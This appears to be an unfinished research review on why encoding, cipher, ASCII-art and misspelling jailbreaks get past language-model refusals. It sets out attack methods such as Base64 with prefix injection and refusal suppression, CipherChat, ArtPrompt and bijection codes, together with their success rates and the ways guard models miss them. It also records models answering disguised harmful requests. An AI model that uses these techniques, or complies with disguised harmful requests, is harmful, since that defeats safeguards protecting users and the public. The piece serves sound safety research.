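# Do cipher, encoding and perturbation jailbreaks exploit the tokenizer or gaps in safety training?

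## Tokens, safety training and the two explanations

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on role play or elaborate instructions, but others keep the request and change only its written form. The attacker might encode the request in Base64, put it through a cipher, swap letters for digits, draw the key word out of punctuation marks, or add random typos. Models that refuse the original request sometimes answer it in the altered form.

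Researchers have two main explanations for why these jailbreaks work. The first is that the tokenizer, the fixed program that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it, turns odd spelling into unfamiliar pieces that don't trigger a refusal. The second is that safety training covered far fewer ways of writing than the model can read. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. A model that reads raw bytes should resist these attacks if the tokenizer is at fault, but it would still be vulnerable to most of them if safety training is.

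### From text to tokens

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Chinese character three. Byte-level models read those bytes directly, but most language models read tokens, which are pieces of text that often match a word or part of one.

Token lists are usually built with byte-pair encoding. As the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) explains, the procedure starts from single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new symbol. It repeats this step thousands of times. In English, "t" and "h" would merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after. The procedure stops at a fixed vocabulary, which has 100,277 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-5. By then, common strings have their own tokens,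 while rare ones remain split into several tokens.

Tokenizers keep most everyday English words whole. Both OpenAI tokenizers split "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." into 13 tokens, one for each word or punctuation mark, with each space included in the token after it. The sentence has 52 characters, so it happens to average exactly four per token. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives about four characters per token as a rule of thumb.

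A typing error changes the picture. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, ran the misspelling "doctro" through a range of tokenizers. GPT-4o's tokenizer, which shares its vocabulary with GPT-5's, has a single token for "doctor" but cuts "doctro" in two. In a short sentence, the clean and misspelled versions come out like this:

- I | would | like | to | see | a | doctor | .
- I | would | like | to | see | a | doct | ro | .

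The damage stays inside one word because the tokenizer splits text at spaces before it merges anything. Other tokenizers split the word differently, and Llama 3.2's gives do + ct + ro. The pieces can also be misleading. *From Tokens to Words*, a 2024 study of how models put words back together, lists several typos of "development", including one in which a stray "f" in the middle yields dev + elf + op + ment.

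The model receives a vector for each token, not the token's letters. Each token has a number, which is used to look up its vector in a table. The GPT-4 tokenizer turns "Hello world!" into 9906, 1917 and 0, according to *The difference between tokens and words* (2025). GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one per token (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). So for "doctro" the model gets the vectors for "doct" and "ro", and it can connect them with doctors only if it learned to do so in training.

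It is normal for a word to be split into several tokens, though. *The difference between tokens and words* also reports that, in a whole English word list, only 6,015 words were a single token, while 37,012 needed two and 26,283 needed three. "Flugelhorn" needs four. A typo is unusual because it splits a common word that the model has nearly always seen whole. This can hurt the model's understanding even without an attack. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better across a variety of language tasks when no word in the input was split.

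The same text can also have several valid tokenizations. Llama 3's tokenizer always splits "penguin" into p + enguin, but its vocabulary also allows peng + uin (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). The sequence the tokenizer normally produces is the canonical tokenization. Retokenization means feeding the model a different valid sequence for the same text, which leaves every byte of the text unchanged.

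### How a model learns to refuse

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, describe the usual training sequence, which starts with pretraining. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. That text contains typos, slang, dozens of languages, program code and encoded strings, and the model learns to handle a good deal of it.

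A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. Instruction tuning trains it on replies that people wrote to user prompts, so that it learns to answer in the same way. Safety training usually follows or overlaps with instruction tuning. People compare candidate replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is a refusal. Some developers also hire people to attack the model in conversation, then train it on what they find.

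These later stages use very little data compared with pretraining. Nobody could write a refusal example for every language, encoding and misspelling that a model can decode, so developers train on a sample of harmful requests and hope that the refusals generalize to the rest.

### The disguises

Base64 re-encodes data in an alphabet of 64 plain characters, using four characters for every three bytes, so "train" becomes "dHJhaW4=". A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another by a fixed rule. ROT13, for example, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns "train" into "genva". Leetspeak replaces letters with look-alike digits and symbols, as in "tr41n". ASCII art draws the letters as large shapes made of keyboard characters, spread over several lines. Random perturbation makes chance edits such as swapped letters or stray capitals, as in "tRian", and the Best-of-N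 attack tries up to N such versions until one succeeds.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Some papers instead report the share of individual attempts that succeed, which gives a very different number for the same attack.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a harmful answer. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted replies into three groups: refusals, on-topic answers to the forbidden request, and unclear cases. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy. The unclear group is important for disguised requests because a model that cannot decode a message may give an irrelevant reply, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

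Reading thousands of replies is slow, so most researchers now use an automatic judge, either a classifier built for the purpose or a chat model with grading instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that every harmless answer a judge wrongly flags adds directly to the attack success rate. Repeated attempts make this much worse, because researchers commonly count a request as broken if the judge flags any one of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at 1%, that is 63% after 100 attempts and practically 100% after 1,000, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

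Real audits show the same problem. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters reviewed 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from four open-weight models under several attacks. They found only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps its two percentages, as the counts show.) The raters' standard was not strict, since an answer with wrong facts could still count as harmful if the model was trying to comply. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

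Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automatic evaluators and checked them against human labels. The combination wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three chat-model judges caught from 6% to 65%. Success rates are therefore hard to compare between papers that used different judges. Comparisons within a single paper are safer but can still mislead, because a judge's accuracy varies with the attack and the model under test, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found.

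### Two explanations at full strength

The best version of the tokenizer explanation is that safety training teaches the model to refuse when it meets dangerous words as familiar tokens. On this account, a small misspelling splits those words into pieces that the model hasn't learned to connect with refusing, but the rest of the sentence is intact, so the model can still work out the meaning and answer. Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, argue for a causal chain of this kind and call it "a central structural mechanism" behind character-level attacks. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that refusal transfers badly to languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many fragments, because safety concepts are only loosely tied to those fragments.

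The tokenizer explanation is appealing because it explains how an edit that a human reader barely notices can have a large effect on a model, since one swapped letter may replace a token with two or three unrelated ones. It also places the fault in a part that engineers could replace.

In the coverage explanation, the tokens are incidental. Pretraining teaches a model to read an enormous range of inputs, safety training covers only some of them, and the model answers harmful requests in the rest. Wei and colleagues named this failure mismatched generalization. Peláez-González and colleagues describe the uncovered inputs as regions of the pretraining data that no preference dataset could feasibly fill. They add a related form of poor coverage, regions where safety training included too few examples to make refusal reliable. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues,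 2026) presents the strongest version of the explanation, concluding that safety tuning is "highly format-specific", to the point where training on one altered form of language does not protect against a slight variation of it.

The coverage explanation can be made to fit almost any successful attack, because its proponents can say afterwards that safety training must have missed that form. It is informative only when it is used to predict which attacks will work or which training will stop them.

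Both explanations can be partly right. A common word split into fragments is a form of input, so if the safety data never include such words, there is a gap in coverage. Li and colleagues' argument depends on this, since it includes the observation that three public alignment datasets contained no deliberately fragmented inputs. On a combined view, the tokenizer determines how far a small edit moves the input from anything familiar, and safety training determines whether the model still refuses. It remains disputed which of the two an engineer would have to change.

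### Five tests

Five kinds of experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. All of them need a model that can read the disguised text, because a model that doesn't understand a request would look safe regardless of its safety training.

| What the experimenter does | If the tokenizer is to blame | If coverage is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the meaning behind ordinary tokens | The model refuses as usual | Refusal fails if safety training missed that kind of code |
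| Changes the tokens but not the bytes | Refusal fails | Refusal holds if only the written form matters, but may fail if unusual cuts are themselves an untrained form |
| Removes text tokens altogether, using images or speech | The attack stops working | The attack works wherever safety training for that medium is thin |
| Extends safety training and keeps the tokenizer | The weakness remains | The weakness closes for the forms added and may stay open for others |
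| Changes the tokenizer and keeps the safety training | Vulnerability changes with the tokenizer | Vulnerability stays about the same |

A simple private code, in which common words stand for other words, such as "garden" for "ticket", can hide meaning behind ordinary tokens. The tokenizer handles every word normally. But the prompt usually has to explain the code, and extra instructions can weaken refusal on their own. Wei and colleagues call this kind of failure competing objectives, where following instructions or continuing a text naturally conflicts with refusing. A careful experimenter would therefore also give the model the same instructions with the request in plain words.

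Research on typos offers a good model for testing the effect of changing the tokens alone. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, wanted to separate the effect of a misspelling from the effect of extra tokens. A stray letter turned "a young swan" into a / you / neg / swan, so they paired it with the correctly spelled phrase split into the same number of tokens, a / y / oung / swan. They studied how models repair typos, but the same pairing would work for refusals. If the model keeps refusing after retokenization, that is strong evidence against the tokenizer explanation. If it stops refusing, tokens clearly matter, but a defender of the coverage explanation can argue that safety training used only canonical tokenization.

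Images and speech reach a model without passing through the text tokenizer, so a noise attack that works on them cannot depend on how the tokenizer splits words. The text version of the attack may still work for a different reason, since developers may have done less safety training on images and speech than on text.

Extending safety training raises a different problem. A model can learn to refuse everything that looks strange, including a Base64-encoded request for a train ticket, which would cut its attack success rate to nearly zero. The experimenter therefore has to test harmless disguised requests as well. Only a model that answers those and refuses the harmful ones has learned what it should be able to learn under the coverage explanation.

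The most direct test is to change only the tokenizer, but it is also the most expensive because it normally means training a model again from the start. Altıntaş and colleagues did the pretraining half of this test. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture and data sources and matching initial values, but gave each a different tokenizer, including one that reads bytes. The amount of text still varied between models. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, but some tokenizers pack more text into each token, so the byte-level model trained on roughly 100 gigabytes of text and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471. The models also had no safety training, and the benchmark measured whether they could answer simple questions. To test refusals, an experimenter would have to give all 14 the same safety training and then attack each one with the same disguised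 requests.

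## Encodings, ciphers and ASCII art that models can read

Anyone can disguise a request in a form that a model can read and check whether the model still refuses, without the expense of training models with different tokenizers. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023, with a question in Base64 as their main example. Their result provided much of the early support for the view that these jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training, although in their controls, encoding the question was not enough by itself.

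### The argument in *Jailbroken*

According to the coverage explanation, Base64 jailbreaks work because safety training probably includes no Base64 requests, which people don't normally send to chatbots. A large enough model learns during pretraining to read encoded strings, and even to follow instructions written in them. It can therefore understand and carry out a harmful request in Base64, but it has never learned to refuse one. Unless refusals learned in English carry over to Base64, the model will answer.

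OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, so Wei and colleagues could support this only indirectly, by predicting which attacks would work and then trying them.

Competing objectives is a different failure, in which the model's other training conflicts with refusing. Attackers can exploit it without disguising the request. In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next. In refusal suppression, the attacker bans the words that refusals usually contain. Wei and colleagues compared each attack with a weakened version. Prefix injection drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of requests, but on only 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!". Refusal suppression drew them on 25% of requests, and on none when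 the researchers reversed the rules to invite apologies.

The researchers ran 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the spring of 2023. Their main test set had 32 harmful requests. Half were examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and half were adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the developers already knew about these requests. The researchers labelled every reply by hand. They also put one harmless riddle (the answer is "unicorn") through each method to see whether the model could handle the format. Each harmful request is worth about three percentage points, so small differences between methods mean very little.

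### A stop sign in Base64

One of the mildest of the 32 requests is "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" Its 45 characters are all ASCII, so it is 45 bytes long.

Base64 encodes bytes three at a time. The first three characters, "Wha", have the byte values 87, 104 and 97, which in binary are 01010111, 01101000 and 01100001. The encoder joins these 24 bits and splits them into four groups of six: 010101, 110110, 100001 and 100001, or 21, 54, 33 and 33. Each number corresponds to one character in the 64-character alphabet, which gives "V2hh". The whole question is 45 bytes, or 15 groups of three, so it becomes 60 characters.

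Base64 preserves no English spelling. A word doesn't have a fixed spelling in Base64 either, because the result depends on where the word falls in the three-byte groups being encoded. Encoded alone, "stop" is "c3RvcA==". In the stop-sign question it straddles two groups, and "a stop" becomes "YSBzdG9w". The tokenizer then splits the string at points unrelated to the original words. A model that answers the question has learned the code, at least roughly.

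Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64. Over all 32 requests, the Base64 attack drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% and from Claude on 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the same requests in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests because it couldn't read the encoding. Wei and colleagues marked 91% of its replies as unclear, and it also failed the unicorn riddle.

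These numbers are out of date, since fixed encodings such as Base64 almost never work against 2026 models. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still matters to the argument because GPT-4 had gained an ability and, with it, a weakness that GPT-3.5 lacked. Wei and colleagues expected larger models to keep gaining weaknesses in this way. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13 (62% of its replies were unclear) but that GPT-5 might.

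They concluded from this that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a small model that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it, and neither can a human reviewer without a decoder.

### Encoding only the question

The attack that scored 34% and 38% encoded the question in Base64 and asked for the answer in Base64 too. Wei and colleagues tested these two parts separately.

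| Version | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: refused | Claude v1.3: harmful | Claude v1.3: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, plain answer | 3% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Encoded question only | 9% | 88% | 0% | 97% |
| Encoded answer only | 6% | 94% | 3% | 94% |
| Both encoded | 34% | 66% | 38% | 56% |
| Encoded question with no instructions | 16% | 81% | 3% | 94% |

Encoding only the question worked far less well than encoding both the question and the reply. It drew harmful answers to three of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and to none from Claude. The models had not misread the questions, because they refused almost all of them. In one published transcript, GPT-4 decodes the request, writes it out in English and then declines to help. Unfamiliar input was therefore not enough to switch off refusal, which carried over to Base64 at least when the model was free to reply in English.

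Wei and colleagues describe encoding both the question and the answer as by far the most potent version, and it clearly is. Their claim that the encoded question matters more than the encoded answer has much weaker support. With GPT-4, encoding only the question produced three harmful answers and encoding only the answer produced two, a difference of a single request. With Claude, the order was reversed, with no harmful answers when only the question was encoded and one when only the answer was.

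They suggest that the form of the answer matters so much because the model's own decoded words guide its refusal. Once GPT-4 has written the request out in English, it is working with the kind of text that safety training covered, and replying in Base64 removes that step. This could still be mismatched generalization, since safety training presumably contains no refusals written in Base64. It could equally be competing objectives, because an instruction to answer in Base64 rules out the usual wording of a refusal, much as refusal suppression does. The experiment can't separate the two, and both probably contribute.

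The results in the table also count against a simple tokenizer explanation. Harmful answers from GPT-4 rose from 9% to 34% when only the requested form of the reply changed. The encoded question was the same string in both cases, so the tokenizer split it into the same pieces.

Leetspeak counts more directly against that explanation. It breaks up nearly every word but leaves the sentence readable, so if the explanation were right, it should get past a model's refusals. GPT-4 refused 84% of the leetspeak requests and gave harmful answers to 9%, while Claude refused them all. Deleting the vowels worked slightly better, with harmful answers to 16% of requests from GPT-4 and 6% from Claude.

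The most successful attacks combined the two kinds of failure. Base64 with prefix injection and refusal suppression reached 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude, and the best versions, which added demands about style and format, reached 94% and 84%. On another 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, the same two versions scored 93% and 89%. *Jailbroken* therefore shows that disguises can contribute a great deal to an attack, but it provides less evidence about how much a disguise achieves on its own.

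### Ciphers and the models that know them

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, tried a wider range of codes and measured whether each model could hold a conversation in them. They used ASCII codes, which replace each character with its number ("train" becomes 116 114 97 105 110); Morse code; a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet ("wudlq"); and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet ("gizrm").

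Before the coded request, the CipherChat method assigns the model the role of an expert in the cipher, explains how the cipher works, and gives three examples, written in the cipher, of harmful questions with compliant answers. The model replies in cipher and a program decodes the reply. To measure the rate of valid replies, human annotators judged whether 50 replies per cipher were natural and relevant. GPT-4 then judged how many replies to the full set of 199 questions about crime were unsafe.

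| Form of the request (English) | GPT-3.5: valid | GPT-3.5: unsafe | GPT-4: valid | GPT-4: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Plain text, described to the model as a cipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

A dash means that the model produced too few valid replies for the researchers to score.

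The paper's title comes from the finding that GPT-4 was usually less safe than GPT-3.5. For ASCII codes, most of that difference arose because GPT-4 read them better. GPT-3.5 gave a valid reply about half the time and an unsafe one 37% of the time, so it seems to have complied at least as readily as GPT-4 when it understood a request.

The other models in the study fit the same pattern, except Claude 2. None of them, including Claude 2, could use the Caesar cipher, and Llama 2 and Falcon could do little or nothing with ASCII codes. Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts, and none of those replies was unsafe, so a model can read a code without being vulnerable to it. Whatever Anthropic did in safety training, Claude 2's refusals extended to ASCII codes, which got past GPT-4's.

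The strangest result, in the last row of the table, involved no encoding. Yuan and colleagues wrote the request and the examples in ordinary English, told GPT-4 that it was an expert in an unnamed cipher, and got unsafe replies 71% of the time, about as often as with the real ciphers. When they called the language "English" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the rate fell to 1%. They take this as a sign that models have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler reading is that the role and the harmful examples together led the model to comply. Unsafe replies were rare with either one alone, at 1% for the examples and 3% for the role.

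That makes the main figures for the real ciphers hard to interpret, because those prompts contained the same role and kind of examples. The researchers also repeated every test with harmless examples in place of the harmful ones. GPT-4's unsafe rate was then 1% in unencoded English and 2% with ASCII codes, so the ASCII encoding added almost nothing. The rate was 25.6% with the Caesar cipher and 39.7% with Morse code.

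This is better evidence for the coverage explanation than the 70% figures. The instructions and the kind of examples stayed the same and only the written form of the text changed, yet refusal became much less reliable for two of the three codes. The result also shows that coverage varied between codes in a way that GPT-4's ability to read them would not have predicted.

### Words drawn in ASCII art

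Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) disguised only the most sensitive word in a request and left the rest in plain English. Their attack, ArtPrompt, replaces that word with an ASCII art drawing, and the prompt instructs the model to work out the word and put it back in the sentence.

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether models could read characters drawn as ASCII art. The test had 8,424 single letters and digits in 234 fonts, and 8,000 strings of two to four characters. GPT-4 did best but identified only 25% of the single characters and 3% of the strings. GPT-3.5 identified 13.5% and 0.1%. They then tried the attack on 50 harmful requests, counting a success only when a GPT-4 judge gave the reply the highest of five harm scores. When free to choose among their fonts, they succeeded on 78% of requests with GPT-3.5, 76% with Gemini Pro, 52% with Claude 2, 32% with GPT-4 and 20% with Llama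 2.

GPT-3.5 could hardly read ASCII art, yet it was the easiest model to jailbreak. This is hard to explain if an attack works only when the model can read the disguised text.

A model can work out a word drawn in ASCII art partly from the rest of the sentence. If someone asks how to book a seat on the 9 o'clock [drawing] to Tokyo, a reader who can't make out the drawing will still guess "train" or "flight". Jiang and colleagues built the attack on this idea, but it doesn't explain why a model that has guessed a dangerous word doesn't then refuse. The coverage explanation would be that safety training taught the model to refuse when the word is written out, but not when the model has to infer it. Their experiments did not test this.

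The reading test also understates how well the models could read the drawings during the attack. It averaged over hundreds of fonts, many of them nearly illegible, while the attack used a handful that all the models read comparatively well. The attack prompt also led the model through the drawing letter by letter. In the published example, the model names all eleven letters correctly before it answers.

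The attack worked better when the ASCII art was easier to read. Stacking the letters vertically, which makes them harder to recognise, cut average success from 52% to 31%, and using fonts that the models read badly cut it to 38%. But improving a model's reading did not necessarily help the attacker. After extra training on ASCII art, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the reading test rose from 10% to 72%, while the share of replies with the top harm score fell from 72% to 64% with a single font. That is a difference of four answers on 50 requests, so it suggests at most that the training did not make the model more vulnerable to the attack.

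Jiang and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly skips a fifth of the tokenizer's merges, which breaks the prompt into smaller tokens. If the attack depended on how the tokenizer split the drawing, this should have disrupted it. Average success stayed at 52%, but it rose from 32% to 56% for GPT-4 and fell from 52% to 30% for Claude. The procedure also added spaces that altered the drawing, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens. The researchers suspect that the spaces acted as a new font.

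### Alphabets made up on the spot

Base64, Morse code and the Caesar cipher all appear in pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues also tried random alphabets, which don't appear there, and GPT-4 couldn't use them even when given more than ten examples. They concluded that a character cipher works only if the model already knows it.

A year later this was no longer true. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, made up a new code for every attempt and taught it to the model within the prompt. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from each letter to some other letter, number or string. The prompt contains an explanation of the mapping, ten translated passages, and then the request in code. A program decodes the reply. The lesson takes up roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, and the attack worked only on models that could learn the code from it.

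On the 320 requests of HarmBench, a standard collection for testing jailbreaks, the method succeeded on 86.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.1% with GPT-4o. People checked every reply that the automatic judge had flagged. Eleven older encodings, including Base64 and ASCII art, together succeeded on 20.9% and 28.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Huang and colleagues allowed up to 20 different codes per request for Claude and 40 for GPT-4o but tried each older encoding only once. Repeated attempts more than doubled the single-attempt success rate on every model.

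The method's real value for the present question is that its difficulty is adjustable. Huang and colleagues could choose how many of the 26 letters to change. With none changed, the text is plain English, and with all 26 changed it is a full cipher. They varied this number on two of the smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and found the same curve on both:

- With few letters changed, the models understood the request and usually refused it.
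- With a middling number changed, harmful answers were most common.
- With nearly all the letters changed, the models stopped making sense, repeating words or returning the question.

The main experiment used codes that changed 12 letters for Haiku and 8 for GPT-4o mini. It used a harder code for the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replacing 16 letters with two-digit numbers.

The low end of this scale is a good control because the model gets the same long lesson and nearly the same instructions, but the request is close to plain English, and the model mostly refuses. So the lesson alone doesn't explain the successes, whereas in CipherChat the role and examples largely did. The curve is also what we would expect from the coverage explanation. As the code gets harder, the model stops refusing before it stops understanding, and the attack works at the levels of difficulty in between.

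### Codes made of ordinary words

Some of the codes replaced each letter with a whole token from the model's vocabulary. In Huang and colleagues' example, "a" becomes "bad", "b" becomes "day" and "c" becomes "to", so "cab" would read "to bad day". A tokenizer can process this text normally because every piece is a common English word in its usual form. The message is nonsense only because the words stand for letters. These codes "also yield working jailbreaks", according to the paper.

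This counts against the idea that a jailbreak needs broken or unfamiliar tokens, because the meaning was hidden behind ordinary tokens and the model still failed to refuse. The two-digit codes suggest the same, since numbers such as 32 and 10 are ordinary text, although Anthropic has not published the tokenizer that split them for Claude.

The evidence is limited because Huang and colleagues give no success rate for the word codes and left out Claude, whose vocabulary they would have needed. Someone who blames the tokenizer could also argue that refusal depends on seeing the dangerous word's own token, which these codes remove as thoroughly as a misspelling does. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what safety training taught the model to respond to, and a different tokenizer wouldn't obviously change it. The word codes show that attacks can work without fragmentation, though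 fragmentation may still matter in some cases.

### Whether decoding leaves too little for refusing

Huang and colleagues attribute their results to "computational overload" and reject the coverage explanation. A model under this attack has to decode the request, work out an answer, encode that answer and also notice that the request is harmful. They argue that the model's capacity is limited, so the more of it translation takes up, the worse the model gets at everything else, including recognising harm.

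They do have evidence that the codes are taxing. They gave the models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and accuracy fell steadily as the codes used to write the questions got harder. Overload would also explain the Base64 ablation rather well, since writing an answer in Base64 is extra work.

Overload and gaps in safety training would both produce a curve that peaks in the middle, so the curve doesn't favour either account. If overload is responsible, moderate codes impair the model's judgement of harm and severe ones impair everything. If gaps in training are responsible, moderate codes fall outside safety training and severe ones are also beyond the model's abilities.

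Other results fit the overload explanation less well. With Google's Gemini models, the success rate kept rising as the codes became easier, even though easier codes put less load on the model. In CipherChat, GPT-4 complied 71% of the time with requests in plain English that involved no decoding, so a high success rate doesn't require overload.

Huang and colleagues also tested guard models, which screen what goes into and comes out of another model. These results are harder to interpret. The guards protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw the full conversation, including the lesson that taught the code. A guard only has to decode the text and judge it, not answer the request, so it should have more capacity to spare than the model under attack. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the guard, the attack's success rate fell by only 10 percentage points, from 73.8%. GPT-4o mini cut it by 9 points and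 wrongly blocked 12% of harmless coded requests. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked nearly everything, including 96% of the harmless requests.

This result doesn't refute the overload explanation, because decoding is demanding even for a guard. But it is a reason not to rely on safety-capability parity alone. Wei and colleagues had argued that a guard needs to be as capable as the model it protects. The guard here was the same model, and it still missed most of the attacks. A guard may need to read a code as well as the model does, but here that wasn't enough for it to reliably recognise harm in the encoded text.

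Stronger models can help distinguish the overload and coverage accounts. If overload is the cause, a model that decodes a given cipher with little effort should start refusing again without new safety training, whereas easier decoding alone won't restore refusal if the cause is coverage. It therefore matters how much effort decoding these disguises still takes.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this cost a name and a formula. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when it answers under attack:

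tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. Because the accuracy of harmful answers is hard to grade, it tests models trained or instructed to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions. The loss ranged from almost nothing, for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, to 92% on mathematics, for one in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. None of the eight attacks was a cipher; the closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. The loss was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, as for the ones with 8 and 70 billion.

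Results for ciphers differ on newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional red-teamers and from outsiders who submitted them for a reward. The questions were harmless multiple-choice items from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model, such as telling it to decode the text first, and kept the best score. They did the same for the questions without a jailbreak.

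Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it could think at maximum length before answering.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: plain | Haiku 4.5: under attack | Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking: plain | Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
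| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (practical virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning of DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the accuracy Opus 4.6 still lost was on CloningScenarios, a benchmark with very long questions, to each of which a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about three percentage points on average. Without long thinking, however, Opus 4.6 fell from 85.9% to 70.9% on GPQA Diamond, roughly the same drop as Opus 4.5.

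The difference in attacks is probably the main reason greater ability helped the Claude models but not the Llama ones. When another model rewrites a question, it may lose or distort information that no reader can recover, whereas a cipher preserves the whole message, so a more capable model can recover more of it. Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this in transcripts from three of the models. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond closely followed decoding success, with a correlation of 0.79, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The more capable models had effectively solved leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code, but a few stranger schemes, including one that hides letters as offsets in a number sequence, remained hard for all of them.

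Models still perform worse when they have to work in a cipher for a long time. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave biology tasks to an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text. When the researchers pressed it to keep its notes and instructions in cipher too, it did so only some of the time. Across five ciphers and four other jailbreaks, its scores fell by an average of 40%.

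For short questions, though, a strong model can now read most ciphers with little difficulty. GPT-3.5 was protected from Base64 attacks because it couldn't read Base64, and that protection is disappearing as models improve. A capable model will therefore answer a coded request unless it refuses or a guard outside the model intervenes. Zhu and colleagues used harmless science questions, so their figures don't show whether refusal recovers as decoding gets easier. But the figures make overload a less likely explanation when a simple cipher still gets past a strong model.

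Zhu and colleagues asked which property of a disguise predicts the loss of accuracy. The number of tokens it added was a strong predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The strangeness of the text, measured as perplexity, had no significant relationship with the loss, whether or not they allowed for length. Perplexity is high when a model finds each next token hard to predict. Some of the heaviest ciphers are long but repetitive, and their individual symbols are easy to predict. A tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces may therefore make a cipher harder to read, but the unfamiliarity of the pieces seems to matter little for understanding, though it could still affect refusal.

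## The case for blaming the tokenizer

The tokenizer explanation is strongest for small misspellings. A model can decode a misspelled word easily and without instructions, so neither competing objectives nor overload readily explains why a misspelling would get past a refusal. Several researchers have concluded that the cause is how the tokenizer splits the misspelled word.

### From a broken word to a harmful answer

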